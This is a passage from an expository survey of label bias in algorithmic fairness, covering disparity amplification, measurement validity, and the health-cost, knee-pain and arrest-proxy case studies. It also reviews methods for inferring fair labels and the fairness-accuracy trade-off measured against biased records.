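Yeom and Tschantz developed a framework for such intermediate cases. Let $\Delta_Y$ be the difference between the two groups' recorded base rates, $\Delta_T$ the difference between their base rates on the target, and $\Delta_{\hat{Y}}$ the difference between the rates at which a model selects them, all in absolute value. A model shows *disparity amplification* if $\Delta_{\hat{Y}} > \Delta_T$, that is, if its selection rates differ by more than the groups' base rates on the target. Yeom and Tschantz want a fairness test to rule out every model that amplifies disparity but allow one that predicts the target perfectly.

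Demographic parity does both if we're all equal. Equalized odds, measured against the record, does both if the record is accurate. Predictive parity allows amplification even when the record is accurate. Suppose that groups A and B have 100 people each, that 50 people in A and 30 in B are qualified, and that the record is right about all of them. A model could select 75 people from A, of whom 45 are qualified, and 25 from B, of whom 15 are. In each group, 60% of the people selected and 20% of the people rejected are qualified, so the model satisfies predictive parity. Yet the gap between the groups' selection rates is 50 percentage points, while the gap between the shares who are qualified is only 20.

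For records that are partly right, Yeom and Tschantz assume that a share $\alpha$ of the recorded gap reflects the target:

$$\Delta_T = \alpha\,\Delta_Y, \qquad 0 \leq \alpha \leq 1$$

If $\alpha$ is 0, the "we're all equal" view holds. The "what you see is what you get" view implies that $\alpha$ is 1, but $\alpha$ can also be 1 when individual labels are wrong, as long as the errors leave the gap between groups unchanged. The matching fairness test requires $\Delta_{\hat{Y}} \leq \alpha\,\Delta_Y$.

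A developer who sets the test at a lower value, $\alpha'$, loses accuracy. Accuracy here means agreement with the target, calculated for each group and then averaged so that a large group cannot outweigh a small one. It can be at most

$$1 - \frac{1}{2}(\alpha - \alpha')\,\Delta_Y$$

This is because a model whose gap is too small must make mistakes in at least one group. The two groups' error rates add up to at least the shortfall, so their average is at least half of it.

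In the firm's record, $\Delta_Y$ is 0.2. Suppose the firm's only mistakes were refusing qualified people from B. The table compares demographic parity, which sets $\alpha'$ to 0, with the model that copies the record.

| True $\alpha$ | Qualified people, A and B | Gap the matching test allows | Best accuracy with equal selection rates | Accuracy of the copying model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 and 50 | 0 points | 100% | 90% |
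| 0.5 | 50 and 40 | 10 points | 95% | 95% |
| 1 | 50 and 30 | 20 points | 90% | 100% |

In the middle row, a model that is right about everyone selects 50 people from A and 40 from B, so it fails demographic parity. It would pass a test with $\alpha'$ at 1, but so would the copying model, which doubles the real gap. A model therefore has to make mistakes to pass when $\alpha'$ is too low, whereas a value that is too high only leaves some mistakes undetected.

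The test compares only totals, so a model can pass it while choosing the wrong people from B, as it can with demographic parity. Yeom and Tschantz therefore treat a failed test as a reason to investigate a model, but do not take a pass as proof that the model is fair.

### Testing whether a measure is valid

The value of $\alpha$ depends on how well the record measures the target. Jacobs and Wallach collect methods that psychologists, educational researchers and political scientists use to assess measurements, and divide them into tests of reliability and tests of validity.

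A reliable measure gives the same result each time if the target has not changed. Britain's Universal Credit benefits system was unreliable in this sense, according to Human Rights Watch findings that Jacobs and Wallach describe. The system added up the wages a claimant received in a one-month window. Someone who was paid £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April could appear to earn £2,000 a month and lose benefits, only because of the day the window began.

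Validity concerns whether a measure captures the right thing. Jacobs and Wallach distinguish seven aspects of validity and treat each as a matter of degree. Several of their examples concern "value-added" models, which school districts use to estimate teachers' effectiveness from changes in pupils' test scores.

| Aspect of validity | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Face | Do the results look plausible? | A respected teacher scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next |
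| Content | Does the measure cover all of the target and nothing else? | Arrests leave out unsolved crimes and include false arrests |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other sound measures of the target? | A teacher scored badly despite excellent reviews from the principal, colleagues and parents |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else by accident? | Medical costs reflect access to care as well as illness |
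| Predictive | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? | Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit well-supported theories about the target? | Income, as a measure of social status, mostly fits the finding that people of low status have worse health, but not for rich students with low incomes |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | Teachers taught to the test when scores could cost them their jobs |

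Accurately predicting new labels of the same kind does not establish predictive validity, because the new labels have the same faults as the old ones. Agreement between measures can also mislead. COMPAS scores would probably agree with scores from other tools that predict arrests, but Jacobs and Wallach warn that this would be false reassurance, because all the tools share the same flaw.

The other six aspects of validity are mainly about whether a measure is accurate and informative, but consequential validity brings in values. Jacobs and Wallach include it because measurements change the world they describe, and they ask which world people wish to live in. A measure can therefore do badly on consequential validity without being wrong about anyone. For example, a work trial could measure present skill perfectly and still do badly if using it kept B out of good jobs.

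*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) applies the framework to a newer kind of label, the score a large language model gives when it is used as a judge. The score stands in for the quality of the work being judged.

### Health costs and health needs

The best-known evidence for this view comes from American health care. Hospitals and insurers use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for extra nursing and appointments. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, examined a widely used one. It used insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and its developers took predicted cost as a sign of need.

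The researchers obtained the scores and medical records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The algorithm looked fair when judged by its own label, cost, but not when judged by health. Among patients in the top 5% of risk scores, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and white patients $34,059. But at the score that automatically put a patient forward for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with the same score, so the result does not depend only on counting diagnoses.

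The gap arose because the health system spent about $1,800 less a year on Black patients than on white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty made care harder to reach, even for people with insurance, and that distrust or discrimination affected how patients and doctors dealt with each other. An accurate prediction of cost would therefore underestimate Black patients' health needs relative to those of white patients.

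A simulation replaced healthier white patients above the programme's threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those put forward from 17.7% to 46.5%.

They then trained three new models in the same way on the same kinds of data, changing only the label. The table describes the 3% of patients each model rated as most at risk, among patients who were not in its training data. Avoidable costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.

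| Label in training | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The choice of label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the group, although each model also predicted the other outcomes reasonably well. Doctors could decide for themselves whether to enrol many of the patients, but they corrected little of the bias. The patients enrolled were 19.2% Black, compared with 18.3% if patients with similar scores had been chosen at random.

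The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data, covering 3.7 million patients, and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. After it and the researchers replaced the cost label with one that combined cost and health, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. The new scores matched illness more closely, but these figures do not measure whether patients' health improved.

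Demographic parity would have been the wrong remedy here. About 12% of the patient records in the study belonged to Black patients, so choosing the same share of each group would have lowered their share of places from 17.7% to about 12%. Black patients needed more places than that because they were sicker on average. The researchers could see this because they measured illness directly instead of assuming that the groups were equally sick.

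### Doctors' grades and patients' pain

Expert judgements can be faulty measurements too. Doctors commonly grade osteoarthritis of the knee from X-rays on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old research on white British people. Black patients in the United States report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Something outside the knee, such as stress, may add to their pain, or the grade may not reflect some damage inside the knee.

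To tell these explanations apart, researchers trained a neural network on 25,049 knee X-rays, using the patients' own pain scores as labels instead of the doctors' grades. They tested it on 11,320 X-rays from 1,295 other patients. On average, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse than other patients'.

| Adjustment | Remaining difference in pain | Share of the difference explained |
|---|---|---|
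| None | 10.6 points | |
| Doctors' grades | 9.7 points | 9% |
| Network's predictions | 6.1 points | 43% |

Reported pain may reflect stress as well as damage, but the network could predict pain only from what an X-ray shows. It might have detected a patient's race from the image and predicted more pain on that basis, but the researchers found that it also predicted pain better than the grades did within racial groups. Much of the unexplained pain therefore seems to come from inside the knee.

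The benefit of the new label depended on the training data. The network explained 4.9 times as much of the racial difference as the grades did, on average, when it was trained on diverse data, but only 2.3 times as much when it was trained on equally large sets with no Black patients.

The change could affect treatment, since patients with worse grades are more likely to have a knee replaced. If doctors considered surgery for knees with both severe pain and severe damage, measuring damage with the network instead of the grades would raise the share of Black patients' knees that qualify for consideration from 11% to 22%. The researchers did not test whether surgery would help these patients, and they could not determine which features of the knee the network had used. The network is a better measure of painful damage than the grades but still a weak one, since its predictions accounted for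 only 16% of the overall variation in pain, compared with 10% for the grades.

### Arrests and offences

In criminal justice, researchers have found faults in the record but no good replacement. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommended arrests for violent crime as a label less open to bias than arrests for drug offences. One reason to agree is that the racial make-up of violent offenders in victims' reports roughly matches that of the people police arrest. Another is that police have less discretion over whether to make an arrest for violence.

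Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, tested this label on police reports from 16 American states between 2007 and 2016. They kept incidents with one offender and one victim, each recorded as Black or white. That left 9,181 killings, 103,309 rapes, 101,133 robberies and about 3.3 million assaults. For each type of crime, they measured how often an incident known to the police led to an arrest.

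Within states, police arrested Black and white offenders at similar rates for murder and rape. For robbery and assault, they generally arrested white offenders more often, contrary to what a critic of racist policing might expect. Most of this difference arose because police forces that dealt with larger shares of Black offenders made arrests in fewer cases. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that police may put less effort into solving the less serious violent crimes when the victims are Black, and that Black communities with a long experience of discrimination may be less willing to help the police.

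Fogliato and colleagues tried to isolate the effect of an offender's race on arrest by adjusting for the circumstances of each crime, but even the direction of the association depended on which crimes they included. They also describe earlier research which found that when Black and white people committed a crime together, the Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested. The data cover only incidents that police knew about, so they cannot show how race affects the chance that police learn of a crime.

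This evidence weakens the case for treating violent arrests as a neutral label, but it does not support a simple correction in favour of one group. Arrest records may exaggerate a racial gap in offending for drug crimes and understate it for robbery. Yeom and Tschantz's model does not cover a record that understates a gap, because $\alpha$ would have to be greater than 1. Arrest rates also vary so much between places and types of crime that a tool trained on arrests can badly underestimate the risk of reoffending for some people, such as sex offenders. Fogliato and colleagues conclude that the police data alone cannot correct these errors. The hospital could compare costs with blood tests and diagnoses, but a court has no similar second measure of who committed a crime.

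### Agreeing on what to measure

Better measurement resolves a dispute when people already agree on the target. The health algorithm's stated purpose was to find patients with complex needs, so evidence that cost was a poor measure of need gave its manufacturer a reason to change the label. If the programme had existed only to save money, cost would have been a reasonable label despite the same evidence. Obermeyer and colleagues note that reducing costs was also part of the programme's purpose.

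Story 1 is this kind of dispute because everyone can agree that the firm wants people who can do the job, and a work trial would show that the firm had refused 20 of them.

In story 2 the trial would confirm the firm's record, so someone could call the record a faulty measurement only by changing the target. Friedler and colleagues show how easily the target can change in college admissions. One college may want to select on ability at the time of admission, another on potential at birth, and a third on the abilities applicants would have had if their class backgrounds had been equal. A measure that is accurate for the first college may be badly biased for the third.

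The same applies to $\alpha$. In story 2, $\alpha$ is 1 if the target is present ability and 0 if the target is the ability applicants would have had after equal schooling. The choice between these values depends on moral arguments like those in the previous section, not on the results of any work trial.

Jacobs and Wallach regard disagreements about how to measure an agreed idea as being about measurement, and those about which idea to measure as being about values. They want people to argue about values openly and not in the language of mathematics. Yeom and Tschantz are less careful about this distinction when they propose that social research and public dialogue should together determine $\alpha$. Research can establish how many of the people the firm refused could have done the job, but people should decide through public dialogue whether the firm should also count those who could have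 done it after better schooling.

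## Whether fair labels can be recovered from biased records

Unlike the hospital in the previous section, many firms, banks and courts have only the record they want to correct. Several researchers have tried to infer fair labels from such a record by making assumptions about how its errors arose.

Fair labels cannot be recovered from biased records without some assumption about how the two are related. *Group Fairness by Probabilistic Modeling with Latent Fair Decisions* (Choi, Dang and Van den Broeck, 2020) gives each person a hidden fair label alongside the recorded label, the features and the group. If the hidden label can be related to the other three in any way, the model can reproduce any data set, whatever the fair labels are. The fair labels are then unidentifiable, meaning that more data of the same kind would not reveal them.

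A model's biased behaviour does not prove that its labels were biased. Amazon's internal hiring algorithm reportedly penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", and most people blamed prejudiced hiring records. Isley and colleagues show that a model trained on unbiased labels could do the same if it lacked a job-relevant feature related to gender, because it would use signs of gender as a substitute. Their admissions model, trained on the original scores, scored female versions of an application about 0.6 points higher than male versions. The difference almost disappeared when they gave the model a broader set of features.

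### Looking for the closest true labels

Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, assume that whoever labelled the data was trying to be accurate but was biased for or against certain groups. They assume that the true labels satisfy a fairness condition, such as demographic parity, and that the recorded labels violate it by some amount. They also assume that, of all the labellings that violate it by that amount, the recorded one is closest to the true one in Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

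For demographic parity, this leads to a simple relation between odds. The odds of a positive label are its chance divided by the chance of a negative one, so a 60% chance means odds of 1.5. For people in one group with given features, let $q$ be the true chance of a positive label and $\tilde q$ the recorded chance. Then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = w\cdot\frac{\tilde q}{1-\tilde q}$$

where $w$ is the same for everyone in the group. A developer can make this correction without changing any label, by giving the group's positive labels $w$ times as much weight in training as its negative ones. Jiang and Nachum prefer this to relabelling, which the law might treat as training on falsified data.

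Suppose 100 applicants from B have the same features and the firm hired 45 of them. An ordinary model rejects them all. If $w$ is 1.5, the 45 positive labels count as 67.5 against 55 negative ones, and the model selects all 100 applicants.

Nobody knows $w$ in advance, so the algorithm searches for it:

1. Train a model with equal weights.
2. Compare each group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate.
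3. If a group's rate is too low, increase the weight of its positive labels and reduce that of its negative ones. If it is too high, do the opposite.
4. Retrain the model, and repeat.

Jiang and Nachum prove that training on the weighted record is equivalent to training on the true labels, except that some kinds of applicant count for more than they do in reality. With the right weights, enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictions approach the true labels. But the algorithm adjusts the weights until the model satisfies demographic parity, so the weights are right only if the true labels satisfy it too. Under story 3, where fewer people in B really were qualified, the algorithm would still raise the weight of B's positive labels. Equalized odds requires a further approximation because it is defined in terms of the true labels, which are unknown.

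The odds relation also fails if the firm mislabels people at random. In the earlier example, where it mislabelled 20% of B's qualified applicants, a $w$ of 1.625 corrects a recorded chance of 48% to the true 60%. But for applicants whose true chance is 90%, the same $w$ raises the recorded 72% to only 81%. A cut-off at one half would still select both sets of applicants, but a firm that ranks applicants would place the stronger ones too low. If the firm refused everyone from one postcode, their recorded chance is zero, and no weight can raise it.

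Jiang and Nachum tested the method on images of handwritten digits, after changing the labels of a random 20% of the training images to "2". Ordinary training reached 88.2% accuracy on the true labels, their method reached 96.2%, and training on the true labels reached 97.9%. However, they gave the method the correct share of twos, 10%, and a firm doesn't know what share of its applicants is qualified. They also tested the method on five standard fairness data sets, but had only the recorded labels for these, so those experiments could not show whether the method recovered the true ones.

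### Recovering the best rule with a constraint

Blum and Stangl require a model to have equal true positive rates across two groups on the biased record, a condition called equal opportunity. They ask when this requirement, with no estimate of the correct labels, yields the best possible rule for those labels. They assume that the best rule selects the same share of each group, has the same error rate in both, and makes its errors at random.

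Suppose the best rule is wrong about 30% of people, so that 70 of every 100 people it selects are truly positive. The firm then records a random 60% of B's positives as negative, so only 28 of every 100 people the rule would select from B have positive labels. An ordinary model rejects all 100, because rejecting them produces 28 errors against the record, while selecting them would produce 72.

Under the constraint, a model that rejects everyone in B must also reject everyone in A. For every 100 people in A whom the best rule would select, this raises the errors from 30 to 70. If the groups are the same size, the 44 errors avoided in B outnumber the 40 added in A, so the model rejects everyone. If A is twice as large, the errors added in A outnumber those avoided in B, so the constrained model selects exactly the people the best rule would.

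Let $r$ be B's share of the data, $b$ the share of B's positives that the firm mislabels, and $\eta$ the best rule's error rate. If mislabelling is the only bias, Blum and Stangl's condition for recovery simplifies to

$$2rb(1-\eta) < 1-2\eta$$

They also allow some of B's cases to be missing. The constraint then works however strong either bias is, as long as B makes up at most a third of the data and the best rule is wrong about fewer than a quarter of people.

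Blum and Stangl considered demographic parity inadequate for recovering the best rule from biased data. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, found conditions under which it does recover that rule. When the only bias is random mislabelling, these conditions reduce to the same inequality.

These results seem to conflict with those of Liao and Naghizadeh, who found that the same constraints leave the thresholds for both groups too high. The two models assume different applicants. In the example above, everyone has either a 70% or a 30% chance of being positive, so moving the threshold from 50% to 60% changes no decisions. In most real populations, some people fall in between, and there Sharma and Deshpande guarantee the right decisions only for people outside a borderline band, and only if the best rule is already fair to those people.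 They also call these models of bias too simple to represent historical bias accurately.

Another of Blum and Stangl's examples shows that labels can be wrong even when both groups have the same base rate in the record. Suppose a quarter of each group is qualified, and B has 40 qualified and 120 unqualified people. Two thirds of B's unqualified people are missing from the data, and the firm mislabels half of the qualified ones. The record then has 20 positive and 60 negative labels for B, a base rate of 25%, just like A's. Reweighting B's labels to match A's base rate would change nothing, although half of B's qualified people have the wrong label.

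### Estimating each person's hidden label

Choi and colleagues make the hidden fair label identifiable by assuming that it does not depend on the group and that, among people with the same fair label and group, the recorded label does not depend on the features. They then fit their model by finding the probabilities that best explain the records. *A Probabilistic Approach to Fairness under Label Bias* (Anchlia and Choi, 2023) uses the model to estimate the chance that each person's fair label is positive.

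They show how this could help an auditor. In their example, two groups each have 100 people, 40 of whom have a positive fair label. A classifier selects 30 of those 40 in each group, so its true positive rate is 75% in both. An auditor who used the recorded labels would calculate rates of 64% and 50% and report a gap that does not exist.

On artificial data with known fair labels and errors that depended on the group, the method inferred 90% to 94% of the fair labels correctly. In one audit of these data, the gap between the groups' true positive rates was 20 percentage points when measured with the fair labels, 4 with the recorded labels and 17 with the inferred labels. The Compas and Adult data have no known fair labels, but the inferred labels matched the recorded ones for 98% of people in Compas and 97% in Adult. Anchlia and Choi take this as a reason for confidence, but a method that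 corrected nothing would match the recorded labels 100% of the time.

The assumptions also rule out refusals based on postcode, since the recorded label would then depend on a feature. The method assumes that the groups have equal base rates rather than establishing it. *GFLC* (Sulaiman and Roy, 2025) likewise builds demographic parity into a newer method for correcting labels.

### Which fair worlds fit the data

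Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, ask whether a data set could have come from a world with equal base rates at all. They imagine a fair world that people can observe only through biased data, and want models that would be accurate in that world. In their version of label bias, the chance of an error depends on a person's fair label and group but not on the features. Let $u$ be the chance that a positive fair label stays positive, and $v$ the chance that a negative one becomes positive. Then

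$$\tilde q = u\,q + v\,(1-q)$$

so the fair and recorded chances have a linear relation in each group. Earlier examples, in which the firm only refused qualified people, had a $v$ of zero.

If the labels are more often right than wrong, every recorded chance in a group lies between $v$ and $u$. A group in which some people have a 100% recorded chance and others 0% therefore has no random errors. More generally, if $m$ is the group's recorded base rate, its fair base rate $p$ must satisfy

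$$1-\frac{1-m}{\max(1-\tilde q)} \;\leq\; p \;\leq\; \frac{m}{\max \tilde q}$$

where each maximum is the largest value for any combination of features. If the groups' ranges do not overlap, random label errors cannot have produced this record from a world with equal base rates.

Favier and colleagues apply the test to two invented data sets. The table shows how many people have a positive label.

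| | First set, men | First set, women | Second set, men | Second set, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's degree | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 | 10 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Master's degree | 24 of 32 | 4 of 8 | 20 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 | 6 of 9 | 20 of 30 | 20 of 30 |
| Everyone | 45 of 63 | 10 of 37 | 50 of 90 | 40 of 90 |
| Possible fair base rate | 5/7 only | 10/37 to 15/37 | 1/3 to 5/6 | 1/6 to 2/3 |

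In the first set, every man with a doctorate has a positive label and every man with only a bachelor's degree has a negative one. The men's labels therefore contain no random errors, and the men's fair base rate must be 5/7, or 71%. The women's fair base rate can be at most 15/37, or 41%, so the test rules out equal base rates.

In the second set, the ranges overlap between 1/3 and 2/3. Any fair base rate in that range fits the data, and the possible answers differ greatly. Here are two of them:

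| People with a positive label | Recorded | If the fair base rate is 1/3 | If the fair base rate is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, bachelor's | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Men, master's | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Men, doctorate | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Women, bachelor's | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Women, master's | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Women, doctorate | 20 | 30 | 30 |

In the first world, the decision-maker wrongly accepted a third of the undeserving men and misjudged a third of the deserving women and a third of the undeserving women. In the second, the decision-maker misjudged a third of all the men and a third of the deserving women. Both worlds would produce exactly the recorded numbers, but the share of women with a master's degree who deserve a positive label is zero in one and half in the other.

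The results for the two data sets reverse under a different standard, equal treatment given the features, which requires men and women with the same degree to have the same chance of a positive fair label. In the first set, women's recorded chance of a positive label is two thirds of men's at every degree level. Refusing a third of the deserving women at random would produce this pattern. In the second, men and women have equal chances with a bachelor's degree or a doctorate, but men with a master's degree have twice the women's chance. Random errors cannot produce that pattern under this standard. Someone therefore has to choose a standard before testing whether a data set fits it.

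The test gives mixed results for the hiring firm. Suppose the features show exactly who is qualified, so A's fair base rate must be 50%. If the firm refused 20 qualified people from B at random, B's range is 30% to 50%, so equal base rates are possible. If B had only 30 qualified people, its rate can only be 30%, and the test correctly rules out equal base rates. But the test also wrongly rules them out if B had 50 qualified people and the firm refused the 20 who lived in one postcode, because a prejudice that follows a feature looks like a real difference between the groups.

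Favier and colleagues acknowledge that real bias may depend on the features, and that the test requires knowing the recorded chances exactly, which nobody does in practice.

They also point out that recovering the fair chances would not change anyone's rank within their group, so correcting the scores amounts to setting a separate cut-off for each group. A fair chance of 50% corresponds to a recorded chance halfway between $v$ and $u$. For the second data set, the cut-offs are 67% for men and 50% for women if the fair base rate is 1/3, but 50% for men and 33% for women if it is 2/3. The data are consistent with both base rates, so a developer needs other information to choose between them.

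### When people are missing from the data

Enforcing demographic parity has different effects under label bias and selection bias. Label bias leaves everyone in the data, so a model that selects equal shares of the recorded groups also selects equal shares of the real ones. Under selection bias, some people are missing from the data, so selecting equal shares of the recorded groups does not select equal shares of the real ones.

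For example, suppose groups A and B each have 200 people, 100 of them qualified, but half of B's qualified people are missing from the data. B then has 50 qualified and 100 unqualified people on record. A model that selects exactly the qualified people selects half of A but only a third of B's recorded members, so it appears to violate demographic parity. To select half of B's recorded members as well, the model would have to pick 75 people, including 25 who are unqualified. In the full population, the same rule would select 125 of B's 200 people, or 62.5%, compared with 50% of A.

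Favier and colleagues prove that this happens more generally when selection bias works against one group's positive cases but not the other's. Their result explains why several fairness methods overshot when Wick and colleagues removed people from the data in simulations, but not when they changed labels.

Reweighing, a method from Kamiran and Calders, fits selection bias better. It weights each combination of group and label so that group and label become independent. The hiring firm accepted 80 of 200 applicants, so each group should have 40 hires after weighting. B's 30 hires therefore count 1.33 times each and its 70 refusals 0.86 times, while A's hires count 0.8 times and its refusals 1.2 times. These weights multiply each group's odds of being hired by a constant, as missing cases do. Jiang and Nachum's method does the same, although they designed it for wrong labels. But in Favier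 and colleagues' own experiments, reweighing did worse than expected even under selection bias, and they had no theoretical explanation.

### What outside evidence adds

Developers can sometimes collect the missing information. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) lets them write assumptions about bias as a short program. The error rates in that program can come from expert knowledge or from a small subset of people with both biased and unbiased labels. Sulaiman and Roy describe a method by Tjandra and Wiens in which a clinical expert checks a small set of medical records, and a model learns from these which kinds of patients have wrong labels.

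The hiring firm could do something similar by offering a work trial to a random 35 of the 70 people from B it refused. In story 1, about 10 would pass. If those who passed all came from one postcode, the firm would learn that too, which it couldn't have learned from any of the methods above.

Several imperfect measures can also help when no correct labels exist. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) shows how to estimate each measure's error rates from the pattern of agreement between them, as long as their errors are independent. Suppose this reveals that a reviewer approves 80% of qualified people and 20% of unqualified ones. If the reviewer approves 44% of a group, the share who are qualified is

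$$\frac{0.44-0.20}{0.80-0.20} = 40\%$$

The method fails if the reviewers all make mistakes about the same people, for instance because they share a prejudice.

Audit studies provide another kind of evidence. Researchers send employers fictitious applications and vary a protected attribute at random, so any systematic difference in the replies must come from the employers. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) uses data from an earlier study of age discrimination, which sent 40,208 résumés to 13,371 job openings in retail sales, office administration, cleaning and security in 11 American cities. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30 and 14% of those aged about 50 or 65. Compared with the youngest group, the callback rate was 18% lower for the middle group and 35% lower for the oldest.

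Because the résumés were equally good on average, fair callback rates should be equal, so the researchers could work out how many labels to change. To choose which ones, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, to predict callbacks from a résumé and the applicant's age group. For each résumé, they estimated the effect of age as the difference between the predicted chances of a callback for a younger and an older applicant. The algorithm then changes labels in pairs, removing a callback from the younger applicant whose age seems to have helped most and giving one to an older applicant, until the rates are equal. On the study's figures, this takes about 400 pairs, or 2% of the labels. The published algorithm picks the older applicants with the smallest estimated effect of age, although by the paper's reasoning it should pick those with the largest. This may be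 a misprint.

Sariola and colleagues used these repaired labels to check a common fairness method, which deletes some older applicants without callbacks from the training data until both age groups have the same callback rate. They measured the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones, so a positive number means that the model favours the young. These are the results for random forests:

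| Training data | Labels used for testing | Difference in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Recorded | 0.038 |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Recorded | −0.031 |
| Equal callback rates by deletion | Repaired | 0.042 |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 0.017 |

The model trained with the common method slightly favoured older applicants when measured against the recorded labels, but favoured younger ones when measured against the repaired labels. The bias towards younger applicants was about as large as the one a model trained on the unchanged data had seemed to show. The direction of the bias changes because, as in story 1, selecting someone whom employers wrongly refused counts as a false positive only against the recorded labels. For a neural network, the difference on the repaired labels was larger, at 0.095.

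The audit study supports the equal callback rates more strongly than the choice of individuals. Résumé features predicted callbacks poorly, with an AUC of about 0.58 for the random forest, so the model's estimates of who suffered from age discrimination are probably rough. The 0.042 figure depends on those estimates. The 0.017 in the last row is also partly circular, because the same procedure repaired both the training and test labels. Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that they had no true measure of applicants' quality, tested few fairness methods and used only one data set.

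The equal callback rates also come from the study's design. The researchers wrote the résumés to be equally good, so the results show how employers treat equal applications, but not whether real older and younger applicants are equally qualified. A firm cannot assume equal base rates for its own applicants just because an audit study had them.

The hiring firm could, however, use an audit to estimate its own error rate. Suppose researchers sent it applications from qualified fictitious people, and it accepted all of those from A but only 60% of those from B. If the firm never hires unqualified people, the 30 people it hired from B imply 30 ÷ 0.6 = 50 qualified applicants, as in story 1. If it accepted all the fictitious applicants from both groups, the record's figure of 30 would be right, as in stories 2 and 3. The audit would not identify the 20 people the firm wrongly refused in story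 1. It also could not separate story 2 from story 3, because fictitious applicants provide no evidence about real applicants' schooling.

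## Whether departing from recorded labels costs accuracy

A developer who adds a fairness constraint to a model usually finds that the model makes more errors. People call this the fairness-accuracy trade-off. Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, found versions of the claim in Google's 2020 white paper on AI regulation and in a 2023 call for research from DARPA, an American defence research agency. Cofone adds that the claim matters in American discrimination law. Courts have said a less discriminatory alternative must be about as effective as the practice it would replace, so a firm can defend its existing model by pointing to a loss of accuracy.

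Developers usually count these errors against recorded labels. If some of the labels are wrong, a model that corrects them appears to make mistakes.

### What a constraint does to measured accuracy

Let $F$ be the set of predictors a developer could choose, and $F_{\text{fair}}$ the ones among them that pass a fairness test. With $R_S[f]$ again standing for the average loss on the recorded labels,

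$$\min_{f \in F_{\text{fair}}} R_S[f] \;\geq\; \min_{f \in F} R_S[f]$$

because the best member of a smaller set cannot beat the best member of a larger set that contains it. In the hiring example, the copying model agrees with the whole record, while any model that selects equal shares of A and B disagrees with at least 10% of it. Demographic parity therefore costs at least 10 percentage points of accuracy on this record.

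The loss of accuracy is often much smaller, and it depends on the method. *ABCFair* (Defrance, Buyl and De Bie, 2024) compared ten fairness methods on American census data. On one task, predicting whether someone had public health insurance, an ordinary model was 78.8% accurate. Only two methods brought every group's selection rate within 10% of the overall rate, looking at sex, age and race separately. One of them, which sets a separate cut-off for each group, was about 77.5% accurate, and the other was about 49.6% accurate.

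These figures all describe agreement with the record. Let $Y$ be a person's recorded label, $Z$ the fair label and $\hat{Y}$ the prediction. If the two labels agree, the prediction is right about both or wrong about both. If they differ, a yes-or-no prediction must match exactly one of them. Therefore

$$\text{accuracy on } Z - \text{accuracy on } Y = P(Y \neq Z,\ \hat{Y} = Z) - P(Y \neq Z,\ \hat{Y} = Y)$$

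In story 1, where the firm wrongly refused 20 qualified people from B, 10% of the labels are wrong. A model that agrees with 90% of the record could therefore match anywhere from 80% to 100% of the fair labels. If the model adds the 20 wronged people to the firm's choices, it matches 100%. If it instead adds 20 random people from the 70 the firm refused, it matches only about 86%, which is worse than the 90% it would get by copying the record. Both models satisfy demographic parity and agree with 90% of the record, so neither fact shows which is better.

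### Simulated fair labels

In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) objected that researchers cite biased labels as a reason for fairness methods and then judge those methods against the same labels. They tested whether the trade-off between fairness and accuracy remains when researchers measure accuracy against fair labels.

Real data rarely include fair labels, so the researchers simulated them in two ways. They generated one data set from scratch and made the fair label independent of the protected attribute. For the other, they took the COMPAS records, treated the recorded reoffending labels as correct, and added a second, biased set of labels. Reoffending rates in COMPAS differ between groups, so they also made a version with equal rates by removing some people.

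They compared six classifiers:

- an ordinary classifier trained on the biased labels
- an ordinary classifier trained on the fair labels, as an ideal that developers cannot normally reach
- random guessing
- a classifier with a penalty for unequal treatment in the training data
- a classifier trained after reweighing, Kamiran and Calders's method
- a new classifier with the same kind of penalty, calculated on extra people who have no labels.

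The penalty is the squared difference between the two groups' average predicted chances of a positive label. It does not use labels, so a developer can calculate it for people who have none. Wick and colleagues measured fairness by the ratio of the groups' selection rates and accuracy by the F1 score. The F1 score combines the share of selected people who are truly positive with the share of truly positive people whom the model selects. They repeated each test ten times.

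The fairer classifiers sometimes scored worse than the ordinary classifier on the biased labels, as in earlier research. They scored better than it on the fair labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias.

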